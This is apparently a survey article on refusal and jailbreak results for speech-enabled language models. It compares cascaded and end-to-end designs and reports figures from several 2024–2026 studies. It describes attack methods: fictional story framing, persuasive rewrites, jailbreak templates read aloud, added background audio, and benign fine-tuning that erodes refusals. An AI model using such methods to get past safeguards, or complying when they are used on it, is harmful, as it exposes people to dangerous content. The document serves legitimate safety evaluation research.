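# Safety of commercial and open-weight audio language models: refusal and jailbreak results for spoken input

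## How speech-enabled models are built, guarded and tested

An audio language model is a language model that accepts speech or other audio as input and answers in text or speech. People encounter these models as a chatbot's voice mode, as agents that answer company phone lines, or as files that anyone can download and run. Developers intend the models to refuse some requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card (a short document published alongside a model), lists six kinds of content that Google does not want its models to produce, including encouragement of violence and instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm.

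A model that refuses a harmful request when it is typed may still answer it when it is spoken. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with harmful requests and found that speech drew more harmful or borderline responses than text. They also surveyed 38 speech model releases and found that only 11 documented a safety evaluation, so outside researchers have had to supply many of the safety figures. Some researchers send harmful requests unchanged, while others alter the input until a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. An input altered this way is called a jailbreak.

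### One spoken request in two designs

Suppose a caller asks a voice assistant how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the caller's speech, a text language model writes an answer to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this chain as the straightforward way to let people talk to a language model. The text model is the backbone, and it may well be the same model that answers typed questions elsewhere. It receives only the transcript, which won't show that the caller is whispering or sounds like a child.

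A guardrail is any safeguard against harmful output, whether trained into the model or added around it, and the chain has room for several:

- **Input check:** a filter reads the transcript before the backbone does and stops the request there.
- **System instruction:** the developer puts standing orders in front of every conversation, including orders about what to decline.
- **Safety training:** the backbone declines because its developer trained it to.
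- **Output check:** a second filter reads the written answer before the synthesiser voices it.
- **Ending the call:** the software that runs the conversation hangs up.

Everything between the recogniser and the synthesiser is text, so a developer can reuse filters made for typed chat.

*When Large Language Models Meet Speech (2025)*, a survey of ways to connect the two, lists delay and error propagation as drawbacks of the chain. The recogniser's mistakes carry through to every later step. If it transcribes "lock" as "log", the caller gets advice about firewood. That answer is harmless, but no guardrail made it so, because the input check and the backbone both received the same wrong transcript.

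An end-to-end model processes audio directly, without first transcribing it. An encoder turns the recording into numerical representations, the backbone processes them, and the model answers in text or speech. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models (2025)*, another survey, lists as an advantage that such a model can avoid the errors that accumulate along a chain of separate models. Tone of voice and background sound can also reach the backbone, which is useful for conversation but gives an attacker more to vary.

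The safety training and the system instruction remain in place, but the two checks no longer have text to work on. A developer can run a separate speech recogniser to produce text for the filter, or use a filter that works on sound. The filters that Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* include VoiceShield, an audio classifier built on the speech recogniser Whisper. Both options add delay, and voice products have little time to spare.

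Safety checks are even harder to time in full-duplex models, which listen and speak at once. The model may start answering before the user has finished the question, so the checks have to run during the conversation. In GPT-Live, the models behind ChatGPT's voice mode, a check can interrupt an answer or end the conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). The user may already have heard the start of the answer by then. A cascaded system can, at least in principle, hold back the whole answer until the output check is complete.

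*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested how much end-to-end models differ from cascades in practice. It compared end-to-end models whose backbones are publicly available with cascades built from Whisper and the same backbones. If an end-to-end model gained something from the sound, its answers should differ from those of its matched cascade. For one model, Ultravox, they hardly did. When sorting news items into four topics, Ultravox and its cascade agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. When both got an item wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found words of the transcript emerging in the models' internal states, and erasing the directions that carried text reduced performance. Ultravox therefore seems to transcribe speech internally and then reason from the transcript.

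Qwen2-Audio behaved differently. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, its agreement with the matched cascade was only 0.54. So models described as "end-to-end" vary, and some work much like a cascade whose separate stages are hidden.

Billa tested topic sorting, sentiment and quiz questions, but not refusals. A model that transcribes internally may also inherit its backbone's refusals, but a safety test has to check this. His results on noise are more directly relevant to safety testing. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy on the sentiment task, while a cascade built on Whisper lost 2.6. Noise can also make a model misunderstand a harmful request and give a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety.

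Product labels are a poor guide to a model's design. ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime as a "Speech to Speech" model, but the company's announcement, *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026), describes it as built on a cascaded architecture. ChatGPT's voice mode has changed design under the same product name. *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Live, A New Model That Brings Human-Like Voice Conversations* (Kanchwala, 2026) traces it from a three-part chain to a single model, Advanced Voice Mode, and then to GPT-Live.

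### Commercial and open-weight models

Outsiders can use a commercial model only through its developer's app or API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive responses. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. Large companies also release open-weight models. Google keeps Gemini's weights private but releases Gemma's, and Microsoft released Phi-4-Multimodal with open weights.

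OpenAI offered several commercial voice models in 2026. On 7 May it announced GPT-Realtime-2, a model for developers building their own voice products, in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). In July it moved ChatGPT's voice mode to GPT-Live, with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). Developers got GPT-Live-1 on 10 September, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The GPT-Live-1.1 update became the default for ChatGPT's paying subscribers on 15 October and reached developers on 19 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 开放 GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026) and Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*.

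Google published its model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on 26 March 2026. On 15 September, it presented a successor, Gemini 3.8 Live, to developers in the post *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026). Amazon's assistant Alexa+ is also a commercial system.

Savoldi and colleagues chose five open-weight models that handle all the languages of their test: Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni from Alibaba, Voxtral from Mistral, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma 4. All five were available by June 2026, but some are older than others. The technical reports on Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal date from 2024 and 2025, whereas the three commercial models in the same comparison were the newest of their families. A gap between the open-weight and commercial results therefore reflects some difference in age as well as in access.

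The form of access also determines which guardrails are present. A developer's filters and monitors run on the developer's servers, so the only guardrail included with downloaded weights is the model's safety training. Whoever runs the model can add an input check or a protective instruction. Feng and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with no added defence, then with VoiceShield, and then with a system instruction meant to make them more careful. But a user who wants harmful answers has no reason to add either defence. Anyone with the weights can also change the effects of the safety training by training the model further.

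### Three things that studies call "the model"

When a study reports that "GPT-Live" or "Gemini" refused some share of requests, the name can stand for different objects.

A consumer app combines a model with a system instruction that its developer wrote and may not publish, input and output filters, and sometimes other models behind the one that speaks. GPT-Live passes harder tasks to OpenAI's flagship text models, and OpenAI tested it with that arrangement in place. So when someone asks ChatGPT a dangerous question by voice and the answer requires expertise, a text model's safety training may affect the spoken answer. Users of an app usually can't choose a version, and the developer can change it without notice. OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the values it published at launch.

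A customer who uses a model through an API gets some of the developer's protections but not the rest of the app. OpenAI runs classifiers over these voice sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its rules on harmful content. The customer writes the system instruction and may add further guardrails. IT之家 reports that GPT-Live customers also choose the model that does the delegated work, which need not be one of OpenAI's. Two companies can therefore build voice agents on GPT-Live-1 that refuse quite different requests.

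Researchers who want to repeat a test prefer a dated snapshot, a fixed version of a model offered through an API. The charts in Google DeepMind's model card identify competing models this way, as in "GPT-4o Audio preview 2025-06-03". But OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-Live 1*, gives the default snapshot the same undated name as the model, `gpt-live-1`, so readers can't tell from that name alone when a test took place.

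Downloaded weights are the simplest case because the file doesn't change until the user replaces it, and another laboratory can run exactly the same file. The system instruction, the settings and any added filter can still vary.

The app and API versions of a model can have different safety results even when they share a name. Diario TI, relaying another outlet's reading of OpenAI's documentation, reports that the API version of GPT-Live-1.1 improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version got significantly worse in four. This second-hand account deserves some caution, but if it is right, a single safety figure for GPT-Live-1.1 cannot describe both versions.

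### From a written question to a score

Most tests start with written harmful requests from an existing collection, which earlier work has sorted by topic. Feng and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, plus 100 harmless ones. Savoldi and colleagues drew 350 requests about matters such as crime, drugs and weapons from one collection and 181 stereotypes about social groups from another.

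The written requests must then be turned into speech. Feng and colleagues used a speech synthesiser, which is cheap and keeps the delivery even. Savoldi and colleagues used human speakers. Fifty-two researchers helped prepare and record the requests in five languages, but only half agreed to release their recordings, so the public set has 26 voices. Human recordings are closer to real callers, with their hesitations and bad microphones, but they are slow to collect, and many of the participants disliked saying the requests aloud.

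The researchers then send the recording to the model, and how much of the request is spoken matters a lot. Feng and colleagues sent only audio. In RedVox, a voice speaks the harmful content and a short written question accompanies it. For example, the voice says that women are less logical than men, and the text asks whether this might be true. Savoldi and colleagues split the request this way because models follow purely spoken instructions less well, and they wanted fewer irrelevant answers. A model could therefore look safer in an audio-only test just because it understood less.

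After the model responds, a person, a classifier or another language model judges the response. RedVox used OpenAI's text model GPT-5.5, which read the model's response and a transcript of the recording but did not hear the audio. It judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was related to the request. RedVox checked this judge against 250 responses that people had labelled by hand, which was necessary because judges disagree.

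Those two verdicts make it possible to identify responses that are safe by accident, which a simple split into "refused" and "complied" would hide. These responses, like the advice about firewood, are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. They were rare in the hand-labelled sample, where 3.6% of responses had nothing to do with the request. But GPT-Realtime-2, which came out as the safest of the eight models, was safe by accident in 9.9% of cases, so some of its apparent safety came from misunderstanding requests.

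### The two rates

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines to carry out. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For *n* harmful requests they are

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i, o_i), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x_i, o_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a request as the model receives it, whether or not it has been altered, and $o_i$ is the model's response. $R$ is 1 if the judge counts the response as a refusal, and $E$ is 1 if the judge counts it as harmful; otherwise each is 0. The formula for attack success follows Feng and colleagues, who also use it for unaltered requests, so "attack" in a table doesn't always refer to a jailbreak. For harmless requests, the refusal rate measures over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one,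 so a high rate is bad.

Suppose a model is given 100 harmful spoken requests. It refuses 70, gives harmful answers to 18, and misunderstands the other 12, giving harmless answers about something else. Its refusal rate is 70% and its attack success rate is 18%. Estimating either rate by subtracting the other from 100% ignores the misunderstood requests, so it would give 30% for harmful answers or 82% for refusals, both 12 points too high.

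A second model that understands all 100 requests, refuses 82 and answers 18 harmfully has the same attack success rate as the first. But the first model didn't understand 12 of the requests, and might have answered some of them harmfully if it had. It gave harmful answers to 18 of the 88 requests it understood, or about 20%. If an update improved only its speech recognition, so that it understood the other 12 and treated them like the rest, it would give two or three more harmful answers and appear less safe than before.

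Some responses don't fit into three classes. Savoldi and colleagues use a fourth, "controversial", for responses that are neither clearly harmful nor quite harmless, and in parts of their analysis they group these with the harmful ones. The attack success rate also depends on how many tries are allowed. In some tests, Feng and colleagues sent several altered versions of a request and counted a success if any one of them got a harmful answer. A model that resists most individual tries can still have a high attack success rate under that rule.

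## Harmful requests spoken plainly

A model's responses vary from run to run, so the number of tries matters even when the request is undisguised. In *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked every question five times and reported both the share of all attempts that drew a harmful answer and the share of questions that drew at least one. They describe their study, which first appeared in October 2024, as the first systematic safety test of audio language models.

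### The gap in 2024

The questions came from FigStep, an earlier project that tested whether models would answer harmful questions shown as images. Yang and colleagues kept 350 questions on seven topics, including fraud, malware and physical harm, and dropped requests for legal, medical and financial advice. They converted the questions to audio with Google's speech synthesiser and paired each recording with a short typed instruction asking for detailed steps.

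Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, judged the responses. In earlier work by Yang and colleagues, it agreed fairly well with human judges (kappa of 0.747 across language models and 0.801 on Gemini 1.5 Pro). They warn that it sometimes flags harmless responses, which would slightly raise the measured rates of unsafe responses.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only commercial model of the five, gave harmful answers to 1.81% of the questions and in 0.44% of attempts. The four open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen series and two sizes of the research model SALMONN, averaged 69.14% of questions and about 51% of attempts. The rates by question are higher because a question counts if any of its five attempts produces a harmful answer.

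The table shows the percentage of questions that received at least one harmful answer in five attempts. The typed questions also included a request for steps.

| Model | Backbone, typed question | Audio model, typed question | Audio model, spoken question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.81 | 44.00 | 77.24 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.81 | 28.48 | 56.67 |
| SALMONN-7B | 80.86 | 63.90 | 67.33 |
| SALMONN-13B | 76.38 | 70.29 | 75.33 |
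| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.38 | 1.81 |

Both Qwen models were built on the same backbone, Qwen-7B-Chat. Their rates for spoken questions were on average 45.15 percentage points higher than the backbone's rate for typed ones, and the study uses this difference to measure how much safety was lost. The middle column shows that about 14 of those points appear even with typed questions, so training the models on audio had already weakened their refusals of text. The other 31 or so appear when the questions are spoken.

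SALMONN, by contrast, had few refusals to lose, because its backbones, two versions of Vicuna, had no safety training and answered most typed questions harmfully. SALMONN's rates are even a little lower than Vicuna's, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its many irrelevant answers. The average of 69.14% therefore combines two models that lost refusals with two that hardly had any.

The typed request for steps also raised the rate of harmful answers. Qwen2-Audio accepts a recording with no text, and when Yang and colleagues tested it that way, its rate fell from 56.67% to 25.43% by question (10.06% by attempt). The backbone's rate on the bare typed questions was 8.10%. Harmful answers were therefore about three times as common for speech as for text without the instruction, and about 2.6 times as common with it. Refusals drop either way, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the instruction.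 The 25% figure is more relevant to someone who just asks a question aloud.

### How a backbone loses its refusals

Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers build these models. The backbone learns to refuse harmful requests from written examples. The developer then attaches an audio encoder and trains the model further so that the backbone can use the encoder's output. This second round of training can conflict with the first, and the resulting model follows spoken instructions without having learned to decline harmful ones.

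To look for signs of this inside the models, the researchers paired each of the 350 harmful questions with a harmless counterpart, such as one about preventing a crime instead of committing it. They recorded each model's internal state just before it answered and plotted the states in two dimensions using t-SNE. In Qwen-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups, while spoken ones were mixed together. Qwen2-Audio still separated the spoken questions, but by a much narrower margin than the typed ones. This is consistent with the scores, which showed Qwen2-Audio to be the safer of the two. The evidence is suggestive at best, because t-SNE distorts distances and the researchers did not alter the internal states to test whether refusals would change.

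Qwen2-Audio's safe responses mostly began with an explicit refusal, such as an apology. SALMONN-7B's safe responses began in much the same way as its harmful ones, and many were safe only because they were irrelevant to the request.

Yang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for Gemini's much better result. Google may have trained Gemini on several kinds of input from the start, whereas the other developers adapted a finished text model, but the researchers could not verify this. Google also runs a safety filter on requests that reach Gemini through its API, while the open-weight models had no such filter.

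Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) give a related account in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* and support it with an experiment. They took three open-weight models that refused most harmful speech and trained them further on harmless recordings, as a company might to adapt a model to its customers. In the worst case, the attack success rate of Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. Even randomly chosen harmless recordings raised the rate in most conditions, though they lowered it slightly in a few.

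The audio encoder did not change during this training, so the damage must have occurred in the backbone. Roh and colleagues found that the backbone still detected harmful content, but its later layers no longer turned that detection into a refusal. They argue that refusals of speech are fragile because the backbone learned them from text, and no training on harmful audio reinforced them.

The two studies explain the failure differently. In Yang and colleagues' plots of Qwen-Audio, spoken harmful and harmless questions were hard to tell apart. Roh and colleagues' models still distinguished the two but no longer refused the harmful ones. Both explanations may be right, since the studies covered different models at different stages of training. For the later stage, Roh and colleagues also found that a written safety instruction brought the attack success rate back to nearly zero without retraining,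 which would be very unlikely if the models could no longer recognise what was harmful.

### Real voices and eight newer models

Synthetic voices and a request for detailed steps make a test less like ordinary use. RedVox, which Savoldi and colleagues released in June 2026, comes closer because people spoke the harmful part of each request. The 52 volunteers came from seven European institutions. Eighteen recorded English, only five of them as native speakers, and between eight and ten recorded each of German, French, Italian and Spanish.

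The requests about dangerous or illegal acts cover crime, drugs, sexual content, self-harm and weapons in equal numbers. English speakers recorded all of these requests and all the stereotypes, while speakers of the other languages recorded half. The published results use only the recordings in the public set, but the models rank in almost the same order on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order).

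Besides the safe-by-accident and controversial classes, Savoldi and colleagues use two others. A response is safe if the model understands the request and discourages it, for instance by refusing or by disputing a stereotype, and unsafe if it supports the request or helps with it. They dropped refusal as a separate measure because a good answer to a stereotype is usually a counterargument, which would count as a failure to refuse. RedVox therefore provides rates of unsafe responses but no refusal rates.

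A human check of the judge, GPT-5.5, shows that the boundary between controversial and unsafe responses is the least reliable part of the results. Two people labelling the same responses agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was related to the request (0.95 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). They agreed less on whether it was safe, controversial or unsafe (0.65), and better when the last two classes were merged (0.78). GPT-5.5 also matched the final human labels better after the merger. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 with three classes and 0.89 with two. GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as GPT-Realtime-2, one of the models tested, and the check covered only 250 responses, about 31 per model, which is too few to rule out a slight bias.

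The next table gives results in whole percentages, which Savoldi and colleagues appear to have rounded down. The overall rates pool all the items, but only about a quarter of these are spoken requests. The rest are typed requests accompanied by a recording of silence or background noise.

| Model | Access | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, other four languages |
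|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | commercial | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | commercial | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | commercial | 3 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | open-weight | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2–5 |
| Gemma 4 | open-weight | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 6–8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | open-weight | 10 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 12–19 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | open-weight | 16 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 15–26 |
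| Voxtral | open-weight | 21 | 18 | 0 | 14 | 24–28 |

The commercial models each gave unsafe responses to at most 3.1% of requests, and Qwen3-Omni did so for 3.4%. Voxtral had the highest rate, at 21%. Savoldi and colleagues describe this as roughly one in four, but it is closer to one in five.

If controversial responses also count as failures, Qwen3-Omni moves ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model, with a failure rate of about 10% against about 16%. Both people and the judge were more reliable when the two classes were merged, so this comparison deserves at least as much weight as the one between 3.4% and 3.1%.

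GPT-Realtime-2 gave 9.9% of its responses safely only because it misunderstood the request, a far larger share than for any other model. It would probably still rank first without these responses, provided that it would have treated the misunderstood requests like the rest. Excluding them raises its combined unsafe and controversial share only to about 5 or 6%, still well below that of the other seven models.

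Accents explain part of the misunderstanding. On the full set of English recordings, GPT-Realtime-2 gave more unrelated but harmless answers to non-native speakers than to native speakers, and this difference was larger than for any other model. But its highest rate of accidental safety, 16%, was in German, where every speaker was native.

### Other languages, and the move from text to speech

Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 5.1% in English to 10.0% in the other four languages. The share of controversial responses rose less, from 10.3% to 13.0%. Open-weight models account for most of the increase. Voxtral's unsafe rate doubled from 14% in English to 28% in Spanish and French, while GPT-Realtime-2's stayed at or below 2% in every language. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in another language than in English, and only in Spanish.

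The Spanish and French results rest on only three released voices each, so small differences between those languages mean little. The overall direction of the results is consistent enough to trust. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that developers have less safety training data in languages other than English. They also note that all five languages are widely spoken and well served by current models. Speakers of less well-served languages may face even weaker safeguards.

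Pooling also hides differences between kinds of request. Controversial responses were most common for stereotypes, where models agreed with harmless-sounding generalisations, such as that Germans are always punctual. A model with many controversial responses may therefore agree with stereotypes like this but still refuse to explain how to get an illegal gun.

Savoldi and colleagues report unsafe and controversial responses together for speech alone. The combined rate ranged from 10% to 44% across the eight models. Phi-4-Multimodal had the highest rate for speech, at 44%, compared with about 32% for all its items. Its pooled result in the table therefore understates how often it fails on spoken requests.

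The open-weight models generally gave more harmful and controversial responses when a recording of silence or noise accompanied a typed request, and more still when a person spoke the harmful part. The first comparison is the cleaner experiment because the typed words were identical and only the irrelevant recording was added. That recording raised Voxtral's rate of such responses by up to 20 percentage points. In 2024, Yang and colleagues similarly found that meaningless audio shifted Qwen-Audio's attack success rate on typed questions by up to 32.58 points. In their plots, such recordings moved the model's internal representation of a question far from its usual position for the same text, into a region where the model's behaviour was hard to predict.

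The second step changes both the channel and how the request is divided, since the typed version is one piece of text and the spoken version is split between voice and text. A model might handle the split badly for reasons unrelated to sound. RedVox has no typed version with the same split and no fully spoken version, so it cannot separate the two effects. Qwen3-Omni was the exception in the first step, where only one of the three kinds of added recording raised its rate.

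### What other 2026 tests add

Studies disagree on whether speech weakens refusals. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open-weight models in English and Chinese, and the models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. RedVox deliberately includes subtler material, even positive stereotypes, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in refusal between speech and text. It tested Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, but no commercial model, on unsafe prompts from 14 categories spoken in a single synthetic voice.

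Roh and colleagues' measurements before any further training also cover only open-weight models. They converted blunt harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection in use since 2023, to synthetic speech. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 0.19% of the requests, Kimi-Audio to 4.62% and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 to 7.69%. On a second collection, SafetyBench, the rates were 3.41%, 14.16% and 11.71%. The choice of requests alone can therefore triple a model's rate. It can also change the ranking, since Kimi-Audio did better than Audio Flamingo 3 on AdvBench but worse on SafetyBench. Still, some open-weight models released after Yang and colleagues' study refuse nearly all blatant requests in plain speech.

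Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested seven open-weight and three commercial models in October 2026 and got much worse results. Their test imitates smart glasses. Each of its 2,902 pairs combines a few seconds of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint with a harmful request in a synthetic voice, such as one about secretly recording somebody in the room.

When the models answered in text, Meta's commercial Muse Spark 1.2 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 15.9%. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 E4B had the next lowest, at 54.3%, slightly below Google's commercial Gemini 3 Flash at 57.7%. The other open-weight models ranged from 66.2% to 86.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which answered in speech, had a rate of 46.2%. Commercial models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones on this test, and the rates for Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both commercial, differed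 by 41.8 percentage points.

These figures do not isolate the effect of speech, because every request came with video and the models had instructions to act as a wearable assistant. The scoring is also stricter than in RedVox. Han and colleagues count every response as unsafe unless the model refuses or withholds the harmful help, so even an answer based on a misunderstanding of the request counts as unsafe. This matters for a model like VITA-1.5, which identified the user's intent in only 33.7% of cases when asked.

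The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 0.19% of AdvBench requests in Roh and colleagues' test, but had an unsafe rate of 76.6% in Han and colleagues' test. Harsher scoring alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. AdvBench requests are explicitly harmful, while many of Han and colleagues' requests sound like everyday questions and become harmful through the person or place they refer to.

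Han and colleagues also asked the models separately what the user intended and who might be hurt. Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of the requests in this sense, but answered half of those. Most unsafe answers from the open-weight models were to requests they had misunderstood. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B misunderstood and answered 43.6% of all requests, and understood and answered another 33.0%. Better comprehension would therefore help most of the open-weight models, but Gemini's results suggest that it would not be enough. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests they understood and 24.4% for those they did not.

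### How far the gap has narrowed

At least part of the apparent improvement from 69.14% in 2024 to single-digit rates in 2026 comes from the change of test. Yang and colleagues and Savoldi and colleagues tested the same version of Qwen2-Audio, yet its rate was 28% of attempts in the first study and 10% of responses in the second.

A comparison within RedVox avoids this problem. Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate is about 7 percentage points above that of the weakest commercial model. For Qwen3-Omni, a later model from the same company, the difference is 0.3 points. Gemma 4's unsafe rate in English is 2%, which matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its rate in the other languages is 6 to 8%. Because these rates are pooled, they don't show whether Qwen3-Omni would be just as close on spoken requests alone.

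Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral both came out in 2025, after Qwen2-Audio, but gave unsafe responses more often than it did. Phi-4-Multimodal did so even though Microsoft had given it safety training and documented that training more thoroughly than most developers do. Voxtral has 24 billion parameters and Qwen2-Audio has 7 billion, so neither a later release nor a larger size ensured better refusals.

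## One jailbreak test repeated as the models were updated

Qwen2-Audio's very different rates in two studies show how much a score depends on the test. To find out whether updates make a model safer, researchers have to ask each version the same questions and score the answers the same way. The closest thing to such a series of tests began in May 2024 with a set of spoken questions for ChatGPT's voice mode. A year later, a team from Stanford and two other institutions tested 17 systems on questions from that set.

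### ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, randomly picked five questions for each of six kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. They turned the 30 questions into speech with OpenAI's synthesiser. OpenAI offered the voice mode only in its app, so they manually played the recordings from a laptop about 10 cm from a phone and labelled the responses themselves.

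They first played the plain questions in a neutral, a female and a male voice. In each voice, 7 of the 30 questions got a harmful answer, and the rate in each category was the same for all three voices. They then used the neutral voice to test two kinds of jailbreak. For the first, the synthesiser read each question aloud with each of five written jailbreaks that had worked well against ChatGPT's text models. The second was a new attack, with three variants, that embeds the question in a fictional story.

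The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Kind of request | Plain question | Written jailbreak read aloud | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Hate speech | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| Physical harm | 40 | 8 | 80 |
| Fraud | 20 | 4 | 93 |
| Pornography | 40 | 0 | 47 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| All | 23.3 | 3.3 | 77.8 |

Shen and colleagues summarise their result as a rise from 0.033 to 0.778. Both numbers are correct, but the first is the rate for written jailbreaks read aloud, which did worse than plain questions with no attack. Compared with those plain questions, fictional framing raised the rate from 0.233 to 0.778, slightly more than a threefold increase rather than the more than twentyfold increase the published comparison suggests.

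Each category has five questions, so a single question changes a category's plain-question rate by 20 percentage points. The overall rate of 7 in 30 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 41%. The effect of the fictional framing is far too large to be due to sampling error, but the ranking of the categories may well be.

The written jailbreaks failed for two reasons. They took 171 seconds to speak on average, and the app sometimes treated a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn. Its replies were then safe only because it had not yet received the harmful question. In most other cases it gave a short refusal, and it gave similar refusals when the same jailbreak text surrounded a harmless question, such as what one plus one is. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard that recognises known jailbreaks, which would explain why the app refused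 harmless questions too.

At about the same time, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, ran a smaller test by hand in the same app. They compared typed and spoken versions of 40 blunt requests from AdvBench, ten in each of four categories. Two of the 40 plain requests succeeded when typed and none when spoken.

Ying and colleagues also tried four automated methods of rewriting the requests. Two of these add text that an algorithm has optimised against another model. They succeeded with one and two of the 40 requests in text, and with none in speech. Ying and colleagues explain that speech loses some of the non-alphabetic symbols these attacks rely on. The other two methods rewrite the request persuasively, and succeeded with 35 and 36 of the 40 requests in text and 32 and 34 in speech. The small drop in speech occurred partly because the app sometimes replied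 conversationally, just agreeing to help and asking for details, which a one-turn attack does not provide.

The two studies found much the same pattern. The app refused most plain requests and nearly all well-known jailbreaks, but it often complied when a prompt used persuasion or a story. Ying and colleagues also typed six jailbreak templates from the internet into the model, and none ever worked, although some plain requests did. They too concluded that OpenAI had added protection against widely circulated templates.

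*Audio Jailbreak* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises both studies for merely converting text tests into speech and running them by hand, without using the acoustic properties of audio. The criticism about acoustics is fair, since neither study looked for an attack that depends on how a voice sounds. But it gives too little credit to the fictional framing, which Shen and colleagues designed for conversation and kept short enough to say aloud.

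### Which system was answering

The app's voice mode almost certainly did not yet use GPT-4o to process audio directly when the two studies tested it, although both treat it as if it did. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but did not release the new voice mode to a first small group of subscribers until the end of July, after both studies had appeared. Until the new mode arrived, ChatGPT used its older cascaded system, with GPT-4o available as the text model.

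The results fit this account. A text model that receives only a transcript cannot distinguish male from female voices, which would explain why the three voices produced identical rates. The persuasive rewrites also worked almost as well in speech as in text. Neither result proves the account, because an end-to-end model might also ignore the voice.

If the app was a cascaded system, the 2024 figures reflect GPT-4o's refusals as a text model, the speech recogniser's mistakes and any filters in the app. The closest comparison in a later test would be another cascade built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's end-to-end audio models, which reached developers in October 2024, would be new systems with no earlier score on these questions.

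### Seventeen systems in 2025

*AHELM* (2025) is a benchmark of audio language models that covers ten aspects, from speech recognition to bias. Its safety test uses Shen and colleagues' questions. *AHELM* applied the test to 14 audio language models and three cascades, each of which joined an OpenAI speech recogniser to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiments ran from 16 February to 1 June 2025.

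Every system received the same written instruction with the recording and had one try per item. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to 0 and capped answers at 200 tokens (word fragments). A language model then classified each response as a refusal or not.

| System | Access or design | Version from | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | commercial | October 2024 | 97.8 |
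| GPT-4o Audio | commercial | December 2024 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | commercial | December 2024 | 96.7 |
| Whisper-1 + GPT-4o | cascade | November 2024 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe + GPT-4o | cascade | March 2025 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o | cascade | March 2025 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 | commercial | May 2024 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | commercial | September 2024 | 26.1 |
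| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | commercial | May 2025 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 | commercial | May 2024 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 | commercial | September 2024 | 26.7 |
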